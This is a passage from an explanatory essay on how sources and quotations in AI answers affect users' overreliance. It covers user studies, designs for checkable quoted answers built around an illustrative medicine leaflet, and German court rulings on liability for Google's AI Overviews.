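Sources helped some participants catch ChatGPT's errors. On a question about how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square, ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. The participant accepted its answer at first, then checked the sources, noticed the error and corrected it. Over the whole study, participants who had checked sources gave the right answer despite ChatGPT's error in seven cases, but still agreed with its wrong answer in four others.

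Participants then repeated the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as a request for sources or for a step-by-step explanation. They submitted the same answer as before in 44 of 47 tasks. Their confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in 8. With so few people these numbers are only suggestive, but more information seems to have raised participants' confidence more often than it changed their answers.

In the experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

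| What came with the answer | People who followed a wrong answer | People who followed a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Links | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and links | 76.9% | 79.9% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Links alone made people follow wrong answers less and correct answers more. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the protection against wrong answers. A developer might still reasonably provide both if the system is usually right. If 10% of answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, they would end up with the right answer about 74% of the time with both and 69% with links alone.

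The rates of overreliance were high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. As a result, the participants' own guesses often agreed with Theta's errors.

Opening a source helped less than one might expect. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. The linked pages were real and relevant, and mostly accurate. If the people who clicked would otherwise have done as well as those who didn't, a click corrected only

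(37.0 − 24.2) ÷ (100 − 24.2) = 17%

of the errors that they would have kept. This is a rough estimate because people decided for themselves whether to click. It is still far below the 74% to 81% from the CSIRO experiment. There, the relevant article or passage opened beside the answer. Theta's links led to whole web pages, where people had to find the fact and sometimes do a calculation with it. With c at 25% and d at 17%, 10 errors in 100 would fall to 9.6.

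Some people followed a wrong answer even when its explanation contradicted it. One question was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta wrongly answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People still followed those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Since people so often missed or ignored a contradiction within one paragraph, they are unlikely to do better when an answer contradicts a separate web page.

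The fourth step may be less of an obstacle. In written comments, 45 participants said they went against Theta when its answer conflicted with the sources. This suggests that people who notice a conflict are often willing to act on it, although comments written afterwards are weak evidence of what people did. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 and reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 47.1%, even though most of those final answers were still wrong.

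*When Should I Trust This?*, a 2026 study of factuality indicators in chatbots, draws a similar conclusion from earlier research, which found that checking sources improved people's decisions but did not eliminate overreliance.

### When evidence makes checking possible

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) offer a reason for results like these. They argue that an AI system's explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Whether it accurately describes how the system reached the answer matters much less to the decision.

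Their main example is a user deciding whether to trust an AI's answer that a maze has a solution. Without further help, the user can check the answer only by solving the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the user can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a path from scratch. But a drawn path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no solution, just as a quotation that fails to support an answer doesn't prove the answer false.

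Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments and looked for cases in which a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The combination did better in all five cases where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did better without the explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, which could have influenced their judgement.

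They count a passage from a trusted source as one of the rare explanations that work, at least for simple facts. If an AI gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence that supports this, the user can confirm the answer by reading one line. Highlighting works less well for judgements about a whole text. In another of their examples, an AI wrongly labels a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The user can't tell from the highlighted words that the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible.

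Fok and Weld also question how researchers define overreliance. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person only 60%, it is sensible for the person to accept the AI's answer, even when it turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would judge people by whether they defer to whichever of the two is more likely to be right. By that standard, accepting 60% of an AI's wrong answers is not always a failure of judgement, but it is still a problem if the errors are dangerous and a short check would have exposed them.

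Detecting an error also doesn't supply the right answer, so a patient who rejects a wrong dose still has to find the correct one. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right 10% of the time and two people who can always tell when it is right. Alone, one person is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. With the AI's help, they reach only 82% and 55%, because they still have to solve the other 90% of the problems themselves. In the CSIRO experiment, participants only had to mark an answer as incorrect, not supply the right one.

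### What a displayed quotation exposes and hides

A quotation beside a generated answer lets the reader compare the two. This can reveal an error only if the quoted words contain the information that the answer omits or contradicts. In the last row of the table, a newer Pellorin leaflet has reduced the daily limit to four tablets.

| Error | Answer | Quotation beside it | Does it expose the error? |
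|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | "Take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours." | "Do not take more than six tablets in 24 hours." | Yes |
| Invented reason | "Avoid it with kidney disease, because it reduces blood flow to the kidneys." | "Do not take this medicine if you have: […] kidney disease" | Yes, if the reader notices that the reason is absent |
| Missing heading | "You can take it with kidney disease." | "a stomach ulcer; kidney disease; an allergy to any of the ingredients" | No, though the allergy is a clue |
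| Lost reference | "Pellorin is safe for pregnant women." | "It is safe for pregnant women." | No |
| Condition on another page | "At 80, you can take one or two tablets every six hours." | "Take one or two tablets every six hours, with food." | No |
| Omitted source | "The daily limit is six tablets." | "Do not take more than six tablets in 24 hours." | No |

In the last three rows, the quotation makes the wrong answer more convincing. A reader who compares the words carefully finds that they match.

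Another of Fok and Weld's mazes illustrates the problem of the omitted source. This maze has three exits, and the AI labels one as the nearest. A drawn path to that exit proves that the user can reach it, but not that the other two are farther away. To verify the answer, the user would need the shortest path to each exit. Similarly, a quotation from the old leaflet can't show that no later leaflet has replaced it.

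Selecting passages for their similarity to the answer, as the CSIRO researchers did, hides omissions from a list in much the same way. If an answer had named two of three threats to an animal, the search would have favoured paragraphs about those two, and the reader might never have seen the third. The experiment didn't test this, because its wrong answers mostly contradicted the article instead of leaving something out.

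The 81% estimate for d therefore applies mainly to errors like those in the first two rows. If half of a system's errors were the hidden kind and displayed passages never exposed them, d would fall to about 40%. Even if people checked every answer, 10 errors per 100 answers would fall only to about 6.

Displaying a quotation with an extractive answer adds nothing, because the answer is already the quotation. Copying prevents most exposed errors, so most of the remaining errors are hidden. An extractive system may therefore have a lower e than a generative one, but also a lower d.

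Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extractive system misleads people in 3 out of 100 answers and a check exposes 10% of those errors. Suppose also that a generative system that shows quotations beside its answers is wrong in 10 out of 100, and a check exposes 80% of those errors.

| Chance of checking | Extractive errors left per 100 | Generative errors left per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0 | 9.2 |
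| 50% | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| 100% | 2.7 | 2.0 |

The generative system leaves fewer errors than the extractive one only if people check more than about 91% of its wrong answers, far more than they checked in any of the studies above. If the extractive system misled people 8 times in 100 instead of 3, the threshold would fall to about 28%, close to the rate at which people clicked on Theta's links.

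## Designing an answer that people can check

People seldom open sources, so a citation protects them only if checking it takes very little effort. Worledge and colleagues call a sentence verifiable if users can easily determine that quotes from known sources support it. In practice, an answer is checkable if users can tell whether a source supports each claim with no more effort than they will actually put in.

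An answer can fail this definition even when checking is quick. The out-of-context quotation "It is safe for pregnant women", for example, would quickly persuade a reader that Pellorin is safe. The total effort also matters. If an answer makes n claims, each takes t seconds to check, and the user will spend at most B seconds, the user can check everything only if

n × t ≤ B.

In the CSIRO experiment, people with retrieved passages took 33 seconds per correct judgement. At that speed, checking the 13 claims in an average AI Overview would take about seven minutes. A pharmacist might spend that long on a question about a dangerous drug, but few people would for an ordinary search. Reducing the number of claims in an answer can therefore help as much as improving its citations.

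Seven design choices follow from the definition. Each removes some errors, leaves others and has a cost.

| Design choice | Error it removes | Error it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword only as much as the question requires | Changes of meaning from needless rewording | A wrong guess about how much an error would matter | Stiffer and sometimes longer answers |
| Have code insert the quotations, and mark them clearly | Altered and invented quotations | Accurate quotations that don't answer the question | Awkward joins between copied and written text |
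| Widen excerpts | Lost headings, negations and nearby conditions | Conditions in other parts of the document | More to read |
| Put a short written conclusion above the quotations | Mistakes by readers who would have to draw the conclusion themselves | Mistakes by the model in drawing it | Readers may stop after the first line |
| Abstain when the passages hold no answer | Guesses | Guesses that the system mistakes for supported answers | Some good answers lost |
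| Show evidence without a verdict on it | Errors that users accept because an explanation sounds convincing | Evidence that users misread | Time, and some correct answers rejected |
| Search separately for contrary passages | Overlooked exceptions and newer versions | Anything missing from the collection | A second search and some false alarms |

A system can prevent errors by abstaining or by searching for contrary passages, even if the user never checks anything. Showing evidence without a verdict helps only users who read the evidence.

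### How much to reword

Worledge and colleagues recommend different degrees of rewording for different uses. The choice depends mainly on how much harm an error could do and whether the source already contains the answer in a form the user can use.

| | A passage already answers the question | The answer needs simpler words, arithmetic or several passages |
|---|---|---|
| **An error could do serious harm** | Quote the passage: "What is the daily limit?" | Write a short conclusion and quote everything it depends on: "I've taken four tablets today. How many more can I take?" |
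| **An error would matter little** | Quote or paraphrase: "How many people took Pellorin in the trial?" | Write freely and cite the source: "Explain the trial to a child." |

Aircraft maintenance is an extreme case because mechanics have to follow approved manuals. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* warns that even a paraphrase may break the rules on following procedures. An accurate rewording could therefore be useless to a mechanic.

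A system that decides how much to reword its source for each question has to guess how serious a wrong answer would be, and even a harmless-sounding question can have a dangerous wrong answer. "Can I have a glass of wine tonight?" is a medical question if the person has just taken a painkiller. A developer can avoid the guess by setting one rule for a whole product, such as treating every question in a medicines app as serious, but the app's answers to trivial questions would then be stiffer than necessary.

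### Setting quotations apart

A semi-extractive answer mixes new text with quoted passages. SEMQA, a 2024 project, introduced this format, a way to score such answers, and QuoteSum, a collection of questions with semi-extractive answers. In SEMQA, the language model can misquote because it generates the bracketed quotations itself.

*Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction* presents its Constrained Hybrid Decoding as a stricter successor because it prevents misquotation. The model can include several quotations from different passages in one answer. It can't end the answer in the middle of a quotation, and the program closes any quotation that reaches the end of its passage. VerbatimRAG also prevents misquotation, by having ordinary code insert the copied sentences.

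A guarantee that text is copied exactly helps readers only if they can see which words it covers. If the model can type quotation marks in its own sentences, an invented quotation will look the same as a copied one. A safer display would reserve one style, such as a shaded box, for text that code has copied from the sources. The program could also search the sources for anything the model puts in quotation marks elsewhere, and remove the marks if it finds no match.

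Google's products place generated and copied text further apart. LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court judgment, describes how AI Overviews attach a link symbol to sections of the text. Clicking the symbol opens a box of search results with links, short excerpts and sometimes preview images. According to LG Berlin II (2026), a Berlin regional court judgment, AI Mode (Google's conversational search) shows a similar box beside the answer, or below it on a phone.

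These excerpts make checking easier, but they accompany a section of the answer rather than a particular claim. The Munich judgment describes them as results that may be relevant as a reference or for further research, so a reader can't assume that an excerpt contains the evidence for a claim. Elicit, an AI tool for researchers, comes closer to a checkable design. Irons and colleagues report that it shows passages closely matching each generated answer.

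### Widening an excerpt

Many misleading quotations need only a few more words from nearby. A program could add them with these rules:

1. Extend the selected words to the whole sentence or list item.
2. For a list item, add the words that introduce the list.
3. If the excerpt contains a word that points back, such as "it", "instead" or "however", add the sentence before. Repeat if that sentence also points back.
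4. If the next sentence points back to the excerpt, add it too.
5. Mark anything left out with "[…]".

If the system selects only "kidney disease" for the kidney question, Rule 2 expands it to the ten-word excerpt "Do not take this medicine if you have: […] kidney disease". If it selects "It is safe for pregnant women", the system adds "Doctors usually prescribe Tamorel instead" because of the word "It", then adds "Do not take Pellorin during pregnancy" because of the word "instead". The excerpt grows from six words to 17, and the added text reverses its meaning for someone asking about Pellorin. For "Pellorin is safe with alcohol", Rule 1 restores "You may have read that" and Rule 4 adds "That is false."

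Simple word matching would sometimes go wrong. The "that" in "You may have read that" doesn't refer to anything earlier, but a crude program would still add the previous sentence, "No.", which is the leaflet's answer to whether children can take Pellorin. A language model would be better at judging which words refer back, and the text is still guaranteed to be copied exactly if the model returns only positions.

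Irons and colleagues describe research on contextualization, which means finding the other material in a document that readers need to interpret a claim correctly. They also cite an earlier study in which people who used retrieved passages worked faster but missed more of the key information than people who searched the full text. Wider excerpts should reduce that problem but can't eliminate it. None of the five rules would connect the normal dose to the restriction for people over 75, which is on another page.

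### A conclusion without a verdict

A short conclusion above the quotations saves the reader from having to combine them. For the person who has already taken four Pellorin tablets, the system could put "Two more at most, and only if your last dose was at least six hours ago" above quotations of the daily limit and the interval between doses. A reader can check this by comparing one sentence with two short quotations and doing one subtraction. Every part of the conclusion needs a quotation below it, so an invented reason would be easier to notice.

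The system should answer the user's question with a conclusion and quotations, but it should not explain why the quotations support the conclusion or put a green tick beside them. A tick suggests that the user doesn't need to check. In the CSIRO experiment, people given generated explanations accepted far more wrong answers than people given passages, though a more neutral verdict might do less harm.

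Before showing an answer, the system can use an entailment model to check whether the quotations support the conclusion, and display only the quotations if the check fails. If the model rejects a sound conclusion, the user loses a convenient summary. Putting a tick beside conclusions that pass is riskier, because a mistaken tick could lead the user to accept an error.

For checking complex answers, the full source may work better than passages, so clicking a quotation should also open the document at the quoted line.

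### When to abstain

How sure a system should be before it answers depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, G the benefit of a right answer and L the harm of a wrong one. Answering is better than abstaining only if

pG > (1 − p)L, which means p > L ÷ (G + L).

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer only when its answer has more than a 90% chance of being right. If the harm and benefit are equal, the threshold falls to 50%. The system has to estimate that chance, and the high guessing rates of some current models suggest that many of them would overestimate it or ignore it.

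Abstention is hard to check. "The leaflet doesn't mention breastfeeding" is a claim about the whole leaflet, so no quotation can prove it. The system can at least tell the user which documents it searched and link to them. Showing the closest passages might help too, but they could mislead a hurried reader. For a question about breastfeeding, for example, the closest passage might be "It is safe for pregnant women."

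### Looking for contrary passages

A search for passages similar to the answer, like the one in the CSIRO experiment, can miss exceptions to it. A second search could combine the medicine's name with words that often introduce exceptions, such as "not suitable", "unless", "children" and "over 75". It could also look for a newer version of each document the answer quotes.

For a question about the normal dose, this search would find "Pellorin is not suitable for most people over 75. However, a doctor may prescribe one tablet a day." This passage could be the most important part of the answer for an older user who didn't mention their age.

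The second search will also raise false alarms. If the answer warns against alcohol, a search for contrary passages will find "Pellorin is safe with alcohol", a claim the leaflet mentions only to reject. The system therefore has to add the surrounding text to contrary passages before it displays them. None of the user studies above tested this kind of search, so it is uncertain how much it would help.

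### The kidney question from search to display

Suppose someone reading about Pellorin asks, "Can I take it with kidney disease?" A system that combines all these choices could work as follows.

| Step | What the system does | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search | It looks for Pellorin and kidney disease in its stored leaflets, by shared words and by meaning | It takes "it" to mean another medicine |
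| 2. Select | A model returns the position of "kidney disease" in the list of conditions | The model picks "Drink plenty of water to protect your kidneys" instead |
| 3. Widen | Code adds "Do not take this medicine if you have:" | The heading disappeared when software converted the leaflet from PDF |
| 4. Look for the opposite | A second search looks for exceptions and newer leaflets, and finds none | The manufacturer has published a new leaflet that the system hasn't stored |
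| 5. Decide whether to answer | The model estimates that the passage settles the question | The model is too confident, or abstains needlessly |
| 6. Write | The model writes one sentence from the selected text alone | It adds a reason from memory |
| 7. Test | An entailment model compares the sentence with the quotation | It accepts an unsupported sentence or rejects a good one |
| 8. Display | The page shows the sentence, the quotation and a link to the line in the leaflet | The user reads only the first word |

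The user would see something like this:

> **No. The leaflet lists kidney disease among the conditions that rule this medicine out.**
>
> Copied from the leaflet "Pellorin 200 mg tablets":
>
> "Do not take this medicine if you have: […] kidney disease"
>
> *Open the leaflet at this line*

The answer makes one claim, and the reader can check it against ten copied words without leaving the page. If the model had written "Yes" by mistake and the test in step 7 had missed it, the quotation would show the error. If the leaflet had been missing its heading, the quotation would be only "kidney disease", and a careful reader would at least see that it doesn't answer the question.

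A missing newer leaflet is more dangerous. Suppose the user has instead taken four tablets and asks how many more they can take, and the manufacturer has cut the daily limit from six to four. If the system has stored the new leaflet, step 4 should find it and change the answer to none for now. If it hasn't, the user will see "Two more at most" above two accurate quotations from the old leaflet. Showing the leaflet's date gives the user a clue, but most people don't know when a medicine's leaflet last changed.

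### Who is responsible for the answer

When a system quotes a page under its author's name, the author remains responsible for the claim, but the company that runs the system may be responsible for any new sentence it writes. German courts have begun to decide whether Google is responsible for the claims in its AI answers.

The case in LG München I started with a search in January 2026 for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, partly because it confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher. On 28 May 2026, the court granted the publisher and a related company an interim injunction that barred Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine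 of up to €250,000 for each violation.

Earlier German rulings had largely protected search engines from liability for the pages they list. An operator had to act only after someone told it about an obvious violation of the law. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews, for four main reasons:

- An overview presents information in its own words and with its own structure. This one confirmed the suspicion in the search and added advice on what to do.
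- It contained statements that none of the linked pages made.
- Google can compare an overview with the linked pages, whereas it usually can't find out whether those pages are accurate.
- People need search results to use the internet, but they don't need overviews.

The court also pointed out that the protection would leave the publishers with nobody to sue over a false statement that was not obviously illegal, because the people who wrote the linked pages had never connected the publishers to those companies.

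Google argued that its links show users the sources of the information, and that users know they have to check AI-generated text. The judges replied that being able to check a statement doesn't normally remove liability for it. They compared an overview to a headline on a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article. They added that overviews would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

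Some headlines overstate the judgment. The court left open whether Google has to check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained twice. Once someone complains, the court would require Google to check even if the violation isn't obvious.

Google told The Decoder that overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). The company would appeal, Foo reported in *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). A spokesperson said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", and Google maintains that the overwhelming majority of overviews are accurate. Even if they are, that doesn't answer the publishers' complaint, which was about particular false statements.

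Four days after the Munich ruling, the court in LG Berlin II took a different view of the same product. The judges rejected a perfume company's request to stop Google from naming its brands in AI answers that listed cheap imitations. One reason was that they thought a reasonably attentive user would see an overview as a new format for search results and not as Google's own content. They also found that Google doesn't steer what the answers contain, while the Munich judges had stressed that only Google can influence the algorithms.

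The two rulings can both stand because they apply different laws. Under trademark law, the question is whether Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication, and a company can be responsible for a false statement without doing that. But the courts made conflicting assumptions about how people read overviews, and neither supported its assumption with research on users. Pew found that people clicked a link in 1% of visits, which supports the Munich court's view that readers rarely check but doesn't show who they think is speaking.

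Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works in practice. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) argues that German courts are converging on holding the operator responsible. It cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich but leaves out the Berlin decision. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could clarify the matter.

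A later case followed Munich. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes a doctor whom AI Mode confused with another former professor, attributing the other man's criminal conviction to the doctor. Google twice declined to act on the doctor's complaints, and on 24 September 2026 a court in Aachen prohibited the statements. The judges said Google would have found that the statements were false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. That may well be true of a simple mix-up between two people, but models that check whether sources support a claim make too many mistakes for an operator to rely on them for every complaint.

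None of these rulings was about an answer made only of quotations. By the Munich court's reasoning, a complete passage under its author's name would be closer to an ordinary search result. But an operator can also create a new statement by cutting or combining quotations, as Google did when it left the words "do not" out of an excerpt about seizures. It would be unfair to hold the page's author responsible for such a statement.

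The combined design would not free an operator from responsibility either, because the "No" above the quotation is the system's own statement. But it would make complaints easier to handle. Grünecker recommends that operators be able to trace an answer to its sources and investigate complaints about it. An operator whose system stores the quotation behind every claim has already done much of this work.

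### Are checkable answers slower and less useful?

The main objection to this kind of design is that most people want a quick, readable answer and will never check it. Worledge and colleagues' annotators found answers less useful the closer they stayed to the source. Quoting also takes extra computing time; on the longest passages, Constrained Hybrid Decoding took about four seconds longer than ordinary generation.

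A rough calculation shows when the extra time pays off. In the CSIRO experiment, people with passages needed about 13 seconds less per right judgement than people with the full article. If every answer takes four seconds longer to produce and each check saves 13 seconds, users save time overall only if they check more than

4 ÷ 13 ≈ 31%

of answers. The two figures come from very different systems, but the result suggests that the objection is right about casual searches, where people check far fewer answers than that. For such questions, an ordinary written answer with links may be the better choice.

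The calculation leaves out the harm prevented by catching an error, which can easily outweigh a few seconds when the question is about a medicine. Much of the loss of usefulness also came from length and missing conclusions, which are avoidable. If an answer starts with its conclusion, hurried readers can stop after one sentence, and anyone who wants the quotations can read on.

Displayed quotations may make people trust an answer more even if they don't read them, as links did in Li and Aral's experiment. The design would then help only if its other steps prevented enough errors before the answer appeared. A developer could test this by planting errors in answers and measuring how many users accept the errors with and without the quotations.
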